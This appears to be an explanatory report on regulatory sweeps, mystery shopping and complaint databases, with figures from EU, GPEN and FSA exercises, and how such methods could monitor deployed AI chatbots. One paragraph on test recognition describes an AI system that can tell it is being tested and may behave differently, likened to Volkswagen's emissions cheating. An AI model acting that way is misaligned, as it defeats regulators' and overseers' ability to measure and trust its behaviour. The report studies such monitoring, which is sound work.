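# Regulatory sweeps, mystery shopping and complaint databases as models for monitoring deployed AI

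## How regulators check products already on sale

Consumer, privacy and financial regulators do much of their work on products already on sale. A shop has to show the full price, a lender has to explain what a loan costs, and an app has to disclose what it does with personal data. Regulators can check compliance from the customer's side through sweeps, mystery shopping and complaint databases, among other methods. Artificial intelligence (AI) services now present the same monitoring problem on a larger scale, because very large numbers of people put questions to them in private and each person gets an answer that nobody else sees.

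No authority can sit in on every sale. It can demand a firm's sales scripts, training manuals and signed forms, but those record what the firm intended or what the customer signed, and may not show what was said. If a bank must give customers a fee sheet before they sign, for example, the file looks the same whether the clerk offered the sheet unprompted or produced it only when the customer asked. The European Banking Authority (EBA) therefore coordinates undercover testing by the EU's national banking supervisors. Such testing lets a supervisor assess a firm "in concrete situations", so it need not rely on the firm's documents, on interviews at its offices or on surveys (EBA, 2021). After running an exercise of its own, the EBA described the result as insight "not readily available through other means" (EBA, 2023).

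### The sweep, the mystery shopper and the complaint file

A sweep is a short, coordinated check of many websites, apps or services by one or more authorities, using a common questionnaire. The European Commission's *Sweeps* page, which concerns only EU consumer law, describes two steps. National authorities first screen the websites in one market at the same time, and then ask traders to correct the breaches they find. Because checkers in different countries answer the same questions, such as whether the first price on a page includes the booking fee, the authorities can count the answers and learn how common a visible practice is among the sites they checked. This method doesn't show them what salespeople say on the phone. If the questionnaire answers suggest an infringement, an authority still has to confirm it before opening formal proceedings.

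Mystery shopping means testing a seller or service by posing as an ordinary customer and recording what happens. The tester may ask questions, buy something or file a complaint, in a branch, by phone or online. The tester plays a persona, an invented customer with stated traits and needs, so the authority learns what happens to a particular kind of customer, such as a borrower with a certain income who asks for a certain loan. CGAP, a group housed at the World Bank that works on financial services for poor people, advises supervisors to recruit shoppers whose real lives fit the persona where possible, and to assign extra traits, such as financial knowledge or style of dress, at random.

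The methodological guide that followed the EBA's report, EBA (2021), breaks an exercise into seven steps. The supervisor sets the goal and picks the products, sales channels and firms. The supervisor or a market research company then chooses the shoppers and personas and prepares the scenarios and questionnaire. Finally, the supervisor assesses the findings and follows them up. The scenario determines what the exercise can measure. A shopper told to keep quiet finds out what staff volunteer, while one who asks follow-up questions finds out how well they can explain the product. The exercise loses its value if staff can guess from the shopper's behaviour that the customer is not real. The results come from only a handful of visits, and CGAP describes them as a one-time snapshot that is not statistically representative.

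A complaint database collects reports from people who say a product or firm harmed them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) runs a well-known one, described on its *Consumer complaint program* page. The bureau forwards each complaint to the company and expects a reply, generally within 15 calendar days. It publishes the complaint once the company has responded and confirmed a commercial relationship with the person, or after 15 days, whichever comes first. It publishes the person's own account only with their consent and after staff have removed personal details. Analysts search the text for new trends and unusual spikes, break down the volume by product, issue and place, and share the material with other agencies for supervision and enforcement. The database covers only what people noticed and reported, so it misses customers who never realised that a fee was unlawful. It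 can also include complaints that nobody has verified.

Authorities combine these methods. One exercise in the EBA's report began with a complaint that foreigners had trouble opening basic payment accounts, and the supervisor sent mystery shoppers to check.

### What sits behind an AI service

An AI assistant answers questions or gives advice in conversation, while an AI agent takes actions on someone's behalf, such as buying, booking or sending messages. The boundary is loose in everyday use. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists handling customer queries and processing refunds as uses for agents, though an assistant could also handle a query. If the software also pays out refunds, a mistake can result in a wrong payment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)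 adds that an agent's surroundings can change unpredictably even within a session, and that people need an effective remedy when its actions have unintended results.

These assistants and agents run on a model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to respond to input. Companies often replace their models with new versions, and each model version behaves differently. The provider is the company that develops an AI model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer is a business or public body that uses the system in its own service. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer. Both terms come from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions, and *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which gives the Act's text as amended by July 2026, keeps them.

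An airline might run a chatbot on its booking site using an AI company's model and its own instructions about baggage and refunds. The customer sees only the airline's logo. Under the Act, the airline may count as a "downstream provider", the term for a firm that builds a model into its own system. If the chatbot misstates the refund rule, the cause may lie in the model or in the instructions, and the customer can't tell which. The CMA says a business is responsible for its AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent.

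The airline's instructions are an example of a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a provider or deployer gives the AI and that the user normally does not see. Providers also write them for their own apps. According to *System prompts*, a page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, every conversation in Claude's apps begins with one. It supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which applies in some chats with web search turned off, and other chats use unpublished versions.

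People can use a model through a consumer app or website, or through a developer interface (API), which lets software call the model directly, often with different settings and safeguards. Testers like the API because a script can send it thousands of questions. But Anthropic notes that its updates to the system prompt in the apps do not apply to the API, so testers who use it may be examining a version of the product that no ordinary customer uses.

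### Why one look is not enough

Four properties of these services make them hard to check. The first is that their answers vary. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that an AI system may behave subtly or even vastly differently when given the same input. This happens because a model usually composes its answer piece by piece, picking at random among likely continuations. A web page that hides a fee from one inspector will usually hide it from the next, but one bad answer from an assistant shows only that the answer can occur, not how often. Suppose a service has a 2% chance of giving a dangerous reply each time it is asked some question, regardless of its earlier replies. A tester who asks ten times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98¹⁰), and needs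 about 150 tries for a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once.

The service can also change overnight with no visible difference on screen, if a provider swaps the model version or a deployer edits the system prompt. Participants in the workshops that informed the report by Rao and colleagues said the pace of vendors' releases made monitoring harder. An outside tester may get no notice of a change, so results are hard to interpret later unless the tester records the date and, where possible, the model version.

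An assistant's answer can also depend on the user. Someone who writes like an expert, mentions being seventeen or has been talking for an hour may get a different answer from a stranger who types only the question. Some services also draw on earlier conversations. Bank staff adapt to customers too, and CGAP recommends comparing personas to see whether staff offer different people different products. The same method can easily be applied to AI assistants, but it is hard to cover all the personas that might affect the answers when people consult one service about their taxes, their health and their marriage.

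One model may also underlie thousands of services. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that a teacher planning lessons and a programmer fixing code may both be using the same model, so a single score across all tasks needs careful handling if it is to describe either use. A flaw in the model can appear in many services at once, under many brand names, and the provider may not know which ones. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that developers do not know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors the use or passes on customers' reports.

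### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Before release, providers run their models through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores, and have specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour. Rao and colleagues regard this testing as valuable but limited, because it happens mostly in controlled settings that cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that people also change how they use a system in response to its output, and that unplanned uses appear. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, made once a system is at least partly in operation.

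Companies can also game a test when they know its format. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars detected an emissions test and reduced emissions until the test ended. The corresponding worry for AI is test recognition, in which a seller or an AI system can tell that it is being tested and may behave differently. Testing after release does not remove this worry, but a tester who looks like any other customer is harder to recognize.

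Much of the monitoring falls to the companies themselves. The AI Act defines a "post-market monitoring system" as the provider's own activities to collect and review experience from use in order to spot any need for correction. The CMA likewise tells businesses to test an agent before they deploy it and to check it regularly afterwards, with a suitably experienced person reviewing its exchanges with customers. Sweeps, mystery shopping and complaint databases are monitoring by outsiders, who have less access to the system. Vadlamani and colleagues sort auditors by access. A company's own teams can examine the model's internals and its training data. Outside researchers and users have "black-box" access, meaning they see only what goes in and what comes out. Regulators generally have more access than that, since they may review documentation or logs. A regulator that sends in a mystery shopper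 deliberately forgoes this extra access, so it learns less about why the system behaved as it did and more about what a customer gets.

### Three questions to ask of any method

In a sweep the authority chooses the sites, in mystery shopping it also chooses the scenarios, and complaints come only from people who decide to complain. None of these methods randomly samples everything that happens to customers, so a regulator needs to distinguish the failure rate from prevalence. The failure rate is the share of tests of a given situation in which the service does wrong. Prevalence is how often a harm occurs across all real use. A tester who asks an assistant about combining two medicines can measure the failure rate for that request without knowing how many people make it.

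Regulators also need to know whether the behaviour they tested is the product's ordinary behaviour. It may not be if the system recognises the test, or if the tester uses the wrong interface or provokes unusual responses. In its guide, the EBA tells mystery shoppers to act like an average consumer and not to provoke or trick staff into a mistake. The same risk applies to AI, because a determined person can push an assistant into saying things that few customers would see. Vadlamani and colleagues raise this difficulty for AI audits: an audit may cover only use "within reason", and somebody has to decide what that includes. Complaints are better evidence of ordinary behaviour because nobody staged the event, although usually no neutral observer recorded it.

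Finally, a bad result may lead to a public report that names no firm, a request for correction or a penalty, depending on the authority's powers. Correcting an AI service can be quick. The CMA advises a business whose agent keeps misinforming customers to refine its prompts and workflows promptly. A new system prompt can take effect the same day, whereas Vadlamani and colleagues think full retraining is too slow for urgent fixes. But a new prompt may fix the answer to one phrasing of a question and not to others, so an authority that wants to know whether the fault is gone has to repeat the test with the original wording and several others.

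## Coordinated sweeps of websites and apps

A sweep begins when authorities agree on a market to check. The European Commission has coordinated sweeps since 2007, when national authorities checked websites selling air tickets. Later sweeps have covered ringtones, consumer credit, online reviews and second-hand goods. Privacy regulators organise sweeps through the Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN), an informal group formed in 2010, and consumer authorities worldwide do so through the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN).

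The common questionnaire has to translate a broad concern into features a checker can see on a screen. In 2022 the EU authorities chose "dark patterns", designs that push people into choices that may not be in their interest. They checked for three kinds: fake countdown timers, layouts or wording that steer people towards one option, and essential information in tiny or pale print. A checker could call a timer fake if it ran out and the offer stayed open. The authorities found at least one of the three in 148 of 399 web shops (37%), but this figure doesn't cover other kinds of dark pattern.

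Each authority then usually decides whom to check. In ICPEN's sweep of social media influencers in spring 2026, two Hungarian authorities reviewed ten influencers each. One of them, the NATCP, says the selection included influencers with different subjects and numbers of followers. Checkers fill in the questionnaire during a fixed period, which can last from a week to a month or more, and the coordinators pool the answers.

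National authorities handle follow-up, and their findings can differ quite a bit from the pooled result. Of the 228 influencers in the ICPEN sweep, 92% published commercial content, and only one in five consistently disclosed it. Latvia's Consumer Rights Protection Centre (CRPC) contributed ten of the 228 and found no significant violations among them. It closed the matter for seven, is still monitoring two and opened a preventive case on one.

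### Black Friday discounts

Under EU law, a shop that announces a price cut must show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days as the "before" price. In November and December 2025, authorities from 23 EU countries, Iceland and Norway checked whether 314 online traders did so during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. 30% did not, according to the European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026).

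The authorities also checked other sales tactics. For most of these, the results give the share of traders using the tactic and the share of those traders who did something wrong. The last column below multiplies the two to give the share of all traders checked who did something wrong.

| Tactic | Traders using it | Of those, at fault | Share of all 314 at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding optional items to the basket | 36% | 40% did not clearly ask for consent | about 14% |
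| Comparing the price with another price | 34% | 60% did not clearly explain the other price | about 20% |
| Countdown timers and claims of scarcity | 18% | more than half were misleading | more than 9% |
| Adding unavoidable fees late in the purchase | 10% | all | 10% |

A reader who took the 60% in the second row for a share of all traders would overstate the problem threefold.

The European Commission sorted the traders checked into three groups: at least 30% broke the rules on price reductions, 40% fully complied, and in the remaining 30% of cases the authorities needed more information. The share that broke the rules therefore lies between 30% and 60%, depending on how the open cases turn out. An article by Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *EU e-commerce survey*, described the last group as complying "only partially", and its headline counted them as offenders, saying that 60 per cent of businesses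 had applied irregular discounts. Ireland's Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC, 2026) rounded the 30% up to one in three in its own announcement, and reminded shops that it had already prosecuted Boots and other retailers over sale prices.

The 30% also does not describe European online shops in general, because the authorities did not choose the 314 traders at random. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, but that margin does not apply here. The Commission says that EU eLab, the AI-based tool that supported the sweep, lets authorities "target their efforts". If any authority used it to pick suspicious shops, the total leans towards offenders. Each trader also counts once, however many customers it has, so the result is a poor guide to how many shoppers saw a false discount.

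### Why some breaches need more than one visit

An inspector who checks a shop's page only on Black Friday can miss a fake discount, because the offer may look lawful that day. In one example from the Commission's 2022 sweep of Black Friday sales, a product cost €27.99 until 2 November, when the price rose to €39.99. On Black Friday, 25 November, the shop cut it to €23.99 and displayed €39.99 as the earlier price, a discount of 40%. The lowest price in the previous 30 days had been €27.99, so the real discount was 14%. In another case, a shop raised a price from €19.48 to €21.66 and advertised the increase as a 24% reduction, using an invented earlier price of €28.81.

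For the 2025 sweep, Luxembourg's consumer authority tracked the prices of certain products at 34 online shops during the month before the promotions and found that 12 shops broke the rules (Chronicle.lu, 2026). It is now contacting the offenders based in Luxembourg and will alert other countries' authorities to problems with foreign shops.

Tracking prices by hand does not scale well, so in 2022 the Commission gave 13 national authorities a tool that recorded the price history of 16,000 products on 176 websites. About half the products carried a discount announcement on Black Friday, and roughly a quarter of those announcements were unlawful. At least 43% of the websites had a violation. This share is higher because a website with a hundred discounts counts as having a violation if only one is unlawful. The more products an authority checks per website, the higher the share will be.

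### Half an hour with a children's app

Privacy sweeps gather a different kind of evidence, because the checker has to use the service as well as look at it. From 3 to 7 November 2025, privacy authorities examined websites and apps that children use. In *2025 Global Privacy Enforcement Network sweep* (2025), Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, had announced more than thirty participants. Of these, 27 supplied results, covering 876 services: 464 websites, 400 apps and 12 uncategorised services. The coordinators, from Canada, Britain and Guernsey, published the findings in GPEN (2026). The checkers, called sweepers, spent around 30 minutes on each service. They created accounts where they could, tried the settings, read the privacy policy and looked for a way to delete the account.

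Age checks were one of the sweep's five subjects. The terms of 517 out of 832 services limited access to people above a certain age, usually 13, but 164 of the 517 made no attempt to check. Of the other 353, 311 relied on self-declaration, where users state their age without proof. Sweepers got round age checks in 460 of 641 cases (72%), most often where the service used self-declaration. Some services had added a simple maths question or stopped users from changing the age they first gave. Sweepers got round these measures too, for instance by reinstalling the app or clearing its cookies.

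The 72% figure comes from 460 successful bypasses out of 641, but GPEN counts only 397 services with any form of age check. Some sweepers may have answered the question for services that had no check, or counted several checks on one service separately. Either way, 72% cannot be the share of age-checked services that a child could get past. The figure is still good evidence that sweepers could often get past the checks with little effort, which may be enough for a regulator deciding what guidance to write.

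Other answers depended on the sweeper's judgement. Sweepers said they would not be comfortable with a child using 343 of the 833 services (41%). They judged 59% of websites suitable, compared with 53% of apps. This six-point gap would have been within the margin of error of nearly seven points even if the authorities had drawn both groups at random.

GPEN had run a similar sweep in May 2015, in which 29 regulators reviewed 1,494 websites and apps (Scoop, *Sweep finds children's websites could do more to protect users*, 2015). Comparing the two sweeps gives mixed results.

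| Finding | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Service used some form of age check | 15% | 45% |
| Account was easy to delete | 29% | 64% |
| Service could send the user on to another site | 58% | 47% |
| Service shared, or might share, data with third parties | 51% | 85% |

The last row for 2025 covers only the 825 services with a privacy policy, and it counts policies that allow sharing, whether or not any sharing took place.

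GPEN warns that the exercise "is not a scientific study". Each authority chose sites to suit its own priorities, so the mix of games, schools and social media may have changed between the two years for reasons unrelated to the market. Two authorities may have reviewed different versions of the same popular app, which would then be counted twice. Sweepers also left some questions blank, and the 2025 questionnaire was more detailed than the earlier one, so some comparisons were impossible.

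The rise in easy account deletion does not depend on the blanks. The 64% figure comes from 481 favourable answers out of 755. If all 121 services without an answer had made deletion hard, the share would fall to 55%, still far above 29%. A different choice of services could account for some of the rise, and these totals can't show how much earlier sweeps contributed to it.

GPEN also says that a sweep is not an investigation, so a sweeper's failure to find the delete button in half an hour does not prove a breach of the law.

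### A sweep that ended in orders

National product safety authorities acted faster in their first joint sweep, which ran from 1 April to 15 May 2025. They checked 1,741 offers of childcare articles, such as prams and pacifiers, on 47 online marketplaces. According to the Consumer Safety Network's *Summary results of the first product safety sweep*, they checked whether each listing showed who made the product and who is responsible for it in the EU, and whether a buyer could identify the product.

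Only 52% of listings gave full details of the manufacturer. The rate was 65% on the five largest platforms, which included Amazon, Shein and Temu, and 24% on the smaller ones. The authorities took 69% of their listings from the large platforms. If they had taken half from each group, the average would have been about 45%, even though the platforms' conduct was the same.

During the sweep, the authorities sent the marketplaces 252 orders and requests about dangerous products or missing information. The marketplaces had replied to 200 of them (79%) by the time the summary was written. In ten cases, a product or listing came back after the marketplace had removed it, which the authorities could know only by checking again. Enforcement was uneven, with Ireland alone issuing 72 of the orders (29%), according to CCPC's *EU and Irish consumer authorities order the removal* (2025).

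The product safety sweep also exposed a weakness of checklists. Some authorities found that the company named as responsible for a product did not exist, or did not know that a seller had named it. A checker who records only whether a company is named would pass such a listing. Some authorities also noticed that listings complied more often on a marketplace's website than in its app, so the choice of interface can change the result even for the same seller and product.

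### Crawlers

Software can do much of this work when the evidence is on the page. A crawler is a program that visits websites automatically and saves or examines what it finds. In 2019 Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping sites, more than 27 times as many as the EU authorities checked in 2022. They found dark patterns on 11% of the sites they crawled. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as part of the history of web auditing.

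The two exercises covered different shops and used different definitions, so the authorities' 37% does not mean that dark patterns tripled in three years. A person who clicks through a checkout may also see things that a program misses. A crawler applies the same rule to every page. It can also return every day, which is how the Commission's price tool caught false discounts. But somebody has to write the rule first, and it has to describe something the software can recognise.

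### Which AI services would be on the list?

All these sweeps started with things an authority could list, such as shops, apps or product offers. For an AI sweep, an authority would first have to decide whether to count models, apps or businesses that have added a chatbot.

A sweep of models would have the fewest targets, and a few authorities could probably cover the leading models. However, customers rarely use a model without a deployer's system prompt, which shapes the responses they get. Jiang and colleagues showed in the laboratory that adding a single sentence can change which option a model recommends. Finding no problems in a model would therefore be weak evidence that an airline's chatbot built on it has none.

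Apps are closer to what people use, and GPEN's sweep shows that authorities know how to choose and check them. But a sweep of apps can count the same problem more than once. The Turkish company Scaleup, for example, offers NOVA AI, which gives users one interface for several chatbots that other companies run. An authority that tested both NOVA AI and those chatbots could record the same bad answer several times and count it as several failing services.

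Businesses with chatbots are the hardest to find. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) made one of the few attempts to find them in *When AI Meets the Web*. They picked 17 plugins, ready-made add-ons that let a website owner install a chatbot running on a commercial model. They identified the trace each plugin leaves in a page's code, then searched for those traces in a public web archive from August 2024 covering 38.3 million registered domains. They found 10,417 websites, and the number had reached 17,474 by April 2025.

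That is about one domain in 3,700 in the 2024 archive, so an inspector picking websites at random would rarely find one. Even an authority working from the list would have found no working chatbot on three sites out of eight. When Kaya and colleagues visited 200 of the sites in September 2024, 195 were still online, 162 displayed a chatbot and only 125 had one that answered. Several chatbots did not answer because their owners had used up their paid allowance with the model's provider.

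It would also miss many larger businesses. Kaya and colleagues excluded more expensive customer service systems such as Zendesk and Intercom and focused on plugins that mostly serve small firms. Some website builders run the chatbot on their own servers as part of a general chat feature, which leaves no clear trace in the page. A public authority with the power to request customer lists from chatbot vendors could use them to fill some of these gaps.

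The choice of unit changes the result as well as the workload. Three of the plugins account for roughly 70% of the sites on the 2024 list. If one of them had a fault, a sweep that counted businesses could report thousands of failures, while one that counted plugins would report a single failure. The business count helps in judging how many firms need to act, and the plugin count shows that one supplier could repair all the failures. Neither measures how many customers encountered the fault, since a florist's chatbot with three visitors a week counts as much as a busy airport's.

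### The closest checks so far

Consumer and privacy authorities appear not to have run a coordinated sweep of AI services in 2025 or 2026, though this is less certain for South Korea, China and the US states. Some sweeps partly covered AI. GPEN included AI products in its 2025 sample, but put them in an "other" group with online dating and sports news. In its influencer sweep, ICPEN checked whether people disclosed using AI to make their posts, but did not check the AI services themselves.

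The nearest equivalent comes from Hong Kong, where the privacy commissioner's office checked 60 organisations, from banks to restaurants, in the first months of 2026. PCPD's *The Privacy Commissioner’s Office has Completed Compliance Checks on 60 Organisations* (2026) reports that 57 of them used AI and that 24 collected or used personal data through it, some through chatbots. The office found no breach of the privacy law. All 24 told people what they would use the data for, though only seven of them mentioned AI tools when they did so, and 19 had assessed the privacy risks before introducing the system. The review resembles a sweep because the office asked many organisations the same questions in one period, but only one authority carried it out. It covered data handling and AI governance, so a good result does not show whether a bank's chatbot gives good advice.

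Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, directly pressed AI developers to explain more clearly how they process personal data. Ten of them, including Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, have made or promised changes, according to Poireault (2026) in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. The office is monitoring their progress and has opened formal investigations into two companies over the Grok AI system. The Dutch consumer authority, ACM, and its privacy counterpart received reports of problems with customer service chatbots and asked the public, businesses and researchers for their views before drafting guidelines.

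Italy's competition and consumer authority investigated three chatbot companies, DeepSeek, Mistral and Scaleup, over "hallucinations", the false or misleading statements that AI models produce. It closed the cases after the companies agreed to inform users better and add permanent disclaimers to their chatbots (Semeraro, 2026, *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on hallucination risks*). DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, but acknowledged that current technology cannot prevent them entirely.

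### A checklist for a conversation

Sweeps can check the fixed parts of an AI service with almost no change in method. A sweep could check the Italian disclaimers across a hundred chatbots in an afternoon, and it could do the same for age checks, privacy policies, subscription prices and account deletion buttons. GPEN's sweepers already had questions for most of these, and they noted that displaying tips telling users not to share personal information with a chatbot was good practice.

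A chatbot can make a false statement about someone's right to a refund directly below a disclaimer, just as a listing can name a responsible company that doesn't exist. The sweeper has to ask about refunds to find the false statement. Because replies vary, two sweepers who report different answers from the same chatbot may both be accurate, so each would need to save the whole conversation.

Coordinators could give all their sweepers the same script. A sweeper might ask each shop's chatbot whether a customer can return opened headphones, then compare the reply with the law and the shop's published terms. For factual questions, at least, this would again give sweepers something like a right answer to check against. A script would help less when a worried customer asks for advice, because a checker would have to judge the whole exchange.

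Longer scripts create the problem that appeared with the Black Friday discounts. Suppose every chatbot in a sweep gives a wrong answer 2% of the time, independently on each question. If sweepers ask each one five questions, about 10% of the chatbots will make at least one mistake. With 35 questions, about half will. A headline that half of all chatbots mislead customers would then reflect the length of the script. The coordinators would do better to publish the share of wrong answers to each question alongside the share of services that made any mistake.

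At GPEN's pace of half an hour per service, visiting the 10,417 sites on the 2024 list once would take about 5,200 hours, or more than 190 hours for each of 27 authorities. Automation would help less than it does with shop pages. Kaya and colleagues could not fully automate even the check for whether a chatbot worked, because plugins load in different ways, change between versions and sometimes require an email address or consent before they respond. They wrote automated checks for three popular plugins and tested the rest of their sample by hand.

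A random sample would be more practical. By checking 300 working chatbots chosen at random from a good list, authorities could estimate the share that fail a given check to within about six percentage points. At half an hour per chatbot, this would take 150 hours. The EU and GPEN sweeps did not choose their samples this way, although a sweep can.

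## Mystery shopping and matched-pair tests in finance

Investment advice seldom has a right answer that a checker can look up, since the same fund can suit one customer and be wrong for another who needs the money in three years. To grade the advice, a checker has to know what the customer said and what the adviser asked and recommended. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator until 2013, collected this information by sending mystery shoppers into bank branches to record their meetings with advisers.

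### 231 visits to six firms

GfK, a market research company, ran 231 visits to six large banks and building societies for the FSA between March and September 2012. *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (FSA, 2013) explains the method in detail. The shoppers were volunteers from GfK's panel and did not know that the FSA had commissioned the work. A shopper who thinks a regulator is listening may ask sharper questions than an ordinary customer.

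Each shopper asked for advice on investing £30,000 to £40,000 for growth. In 90% of visits the shopper wanted to invest for at least five years, and in the other 10% for three to four years. Shoppers had no script beyond that. They behaved naturally, answered the adviser's questions from their own real finances, and went as far through the sale as they could without buying.

Mystery shoppers who use their real finances can answer an adviser's questions about income, debts, family plans and fear of losing money, whereas few people could keep up an invented life through all of that. But no two shoppers present the same case, so one firm may happen to get harder customers than another.

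GfK left out people with more than £150,000 in assets, because a bank might have referred them to its service for wealthy clients. It also left out anyone with more than £15,000 of unsecured debt, because an adviser might have told them to pay it off. The results therefore don't cover the people with the heaviest debts, whom a bad investment could harm badly. No shopper visited the same firm twice or made more than two visits, so at least 116 people took part and no one unusual shopper could sway the results.

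The FSA then graded each case against its existing conduct rules, using the recording and the paperwork. Advice was unsuitable in 11% of visits. In a further 15%, the adviser had not asked enough to tell whether the advice was suitable, which also broke the rules. One adviser learned that a customer owed about £9,000 on credit cards and was making only the minimum payments, but still recommended an investment fund, even though the interest on the debt was likely to exceed the fund's returns.

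Another customer struggled with a questionnaire about her attitude to risk. When asked whether she worried about money more than her friends did, she said she had no idea and told the adviser to put "in between". The adviser accepted the answer, which completed the risk assessment on paper, and recommended a fund that matched her score. The FSA judged the fund too risky for her.

### The file and the recording

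A customer told her adviser that she wanted to invest for three years and then spend the money on a holiday. The bank wrote in its report that she wanted to invest for "at least five years". A reviewer who saw only the file would have approved the sale, because the file showed a medium-term product sold to a medium-term investor. In 17% of visits, the report was misleading or left out the drawbacks of the advice. Most of the misleading statements were in reports that did not match the meeting.

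Some advisers also entered false details to get past their own firm's controls. Several banks had software that limited how much risk an inexperienced customer could take. One adviser told a customer that with a five-year term the system would probably "drop you to cautious", so they might need a longer term, though the customer could take the money out after three years. The adviser then entered 20 years. Other advisers overstated a customer's income. The banks' software would have recorded these sales as compliant.

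The FSA did not think the false entries had led to bad outcomes in the visits it assessed, because the software had sometimes blocked advice that would have been suitable. It was more worried that if the customer later complained, the bank's complaints team would consult a file that contained a 20-year term, and could well reject the complaint.

Files are still useful, though. In 2014 the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), fined Santander, one of the six firms, £12.4 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) contains the results of several earlier reviews. In 2011 outside consultants had examined 50 files on one of the bank's investment products and rated 12% of the sales unsuitable and 30% unclear. In the FSA's visits to Santander the next year, the shares were 11% and 26%. The samples and products differed, but the similar results suggest that a careful reviewer can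 find missing information in a file, although an invented detail, such as the 20-year term, is much harder to spot.

Santander ran 66 mystery shopping visits of its own in 2011 and 2012. It disciplined or retrained individual advisers but never added up the results, so senior managers did not learn that 18% of the recommendations were unsuitable and another 17% unclear. The FCA found that few customers had complained about these investments, so complaints did not reveal the problem either. Customers who had made money on an unsuitable product had little reason to complain, and the FCA found that losses might be low because most stock markets had risen since 2010.

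### How much 11% of 231 can support

If GfK had sent other shoppers on other days, it would have measured a share of unsuitable advice somewhat higher or lower than 11%. This chance variation is called sampling error. Its typical size, the standard error, is about √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) for a share *p* measured in *n* independent visits. Here that is √(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 231), or 2.1 percentage points. The conventional 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about four points, so the true share at the six firms could easily have been anywhere from 7% to 15%.

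That is precise enough to judge the six firms as a group. Even at 7%, one customer in 14 would get unsuitable advice, and a regulator can act without knowing whether the true figure is 9% or 13%.

The estimate for a single firm is less precise. An equal split would give each firm about 38 visits, and the same formula then gives a margin of ten points, or a range from 1% to 21%. That formula is unreliable for so few cases. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives about 4% to 25%. Such a result is good evidence that the firm sometimes gives unsuitable advice, and it justifies a closer look. It does not justify ranking firms, because two firms with rates near 11% would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

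Santander's result shows that mystery shopping is less precise for a single firm than for the whole group. Advice was unsuitable or unclear in 37% of the FSA's visits to the bank, against 26% across all six firms. If Santander received about 38 visits, its margin of error was 15 percentage points, so the 11-point gap could be due to chance. To measure every firm as precisely as the whole group, the FSA would have needed 231 visits to each, or nearly 1,400 in all. The FCA had much more evidence when it fined the bank, including the consultants' reviews, an internal audit and the design of the sales process.

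The margin of error accounts only for chance, not for the use of volunteer shoppers or the choice of scenario, and the scenario may have had a large effect here. According to the FSA, most of the visits with the three-to-four-year scenario ended in unsuitable advice. There were about 23 such visits, so at least 12 of the roughly 25 unsuitable cases overall came from them. If exactly 12 did, the rate in the other 208 visits was about 6%. Had the FSA used the three-to-four-year scenario in half the visits instead of a tenth, and had advisers behaved the same way, the headline rate could have been close to 30%.

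The FSA kept the short scenario rare because a good adviser would probably not recommend an investment to someone who needs the money that soon, which would leave no investment advice to assess. But the 11% failure rate applies to that mix of requests, so it does not measure how often real customers receive unsuitable advice.

### Shoppers' impressions in eight countries

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) ran a larger exercise, but each visit produced weaker evidence. Between January and November 2024, shoppers in eight EU countries asked insurers, banks, brokers and post offices about products that combine life insurance with an investment. They made 568 visits, of which 454 were valid, meaning the seller discussed at least one such product in detail. The results therefore exclude shoppers whom a seller dismissed after a few minutes.

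EIOPA could not record the mystery shopping visits described in *Uncovering the IBIP Sales Process* (2025). Its findings on what sellers asked and explained come from questionnaires that the shoppers filled in, so they depend on what the shoppers noticed and remembered. National supervisors judged whether the products fitted the shoppers' needs, but they too relied on the shoppers to report which products the sellers had offered. EIOPA did not use the results to judge whether any seller had complied with the law.

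Shoppers reported that sellers checked whether the customer could hold the product for long enough in 74% of visits, but asked properly about tolerance for risk and loss in only 45%. Sellers explained costs less clearly than any other feature, with 45% of shoppers reporting detailed information about them.

EIOPA found that 84% of the products offered were consistent with at least one of the shopper's needs, which was the least demanding measure in the exercise. Supervisors had looked at five features, including risk, expected return and the penalty for leaving early. If each feature had only a 30% chance of fitting, independently of the others, a product would still fit on at least one feature 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The results for individual features are more useful. For example, only 29% of products were consistent with the shopper's goal for returns.

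EIOPA also scored each visit for how fully the seller had asked about the customer's needs and how well the product fitted them, and found a very weak correlation between the two scores. Meetings lasted 42 minutes on average, and longer ones did not lead to better products. Shoppers who believed they had received detailed advice did no better than the rest.

One explanation is that sellers ask the required questions and then recommend whatever they would have recommended anyway. In Britain, the FSA had recordings of some advisers collecting the right information and ignoring it. The other explanation is poor measurement. A shopper who forgets half the questions makes a thorough meeting look careless, and errors like that can hide a real link between questioning and good advice. EIOPA noticed that shoppers often thought they had received detailed advice even when they had not received the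 written summary that several of the countries require. The evidence is too weak to conclude that careful questioning is pointless, but a supervisor would be unwise to treat the number of questions asked as a measure of good advice.

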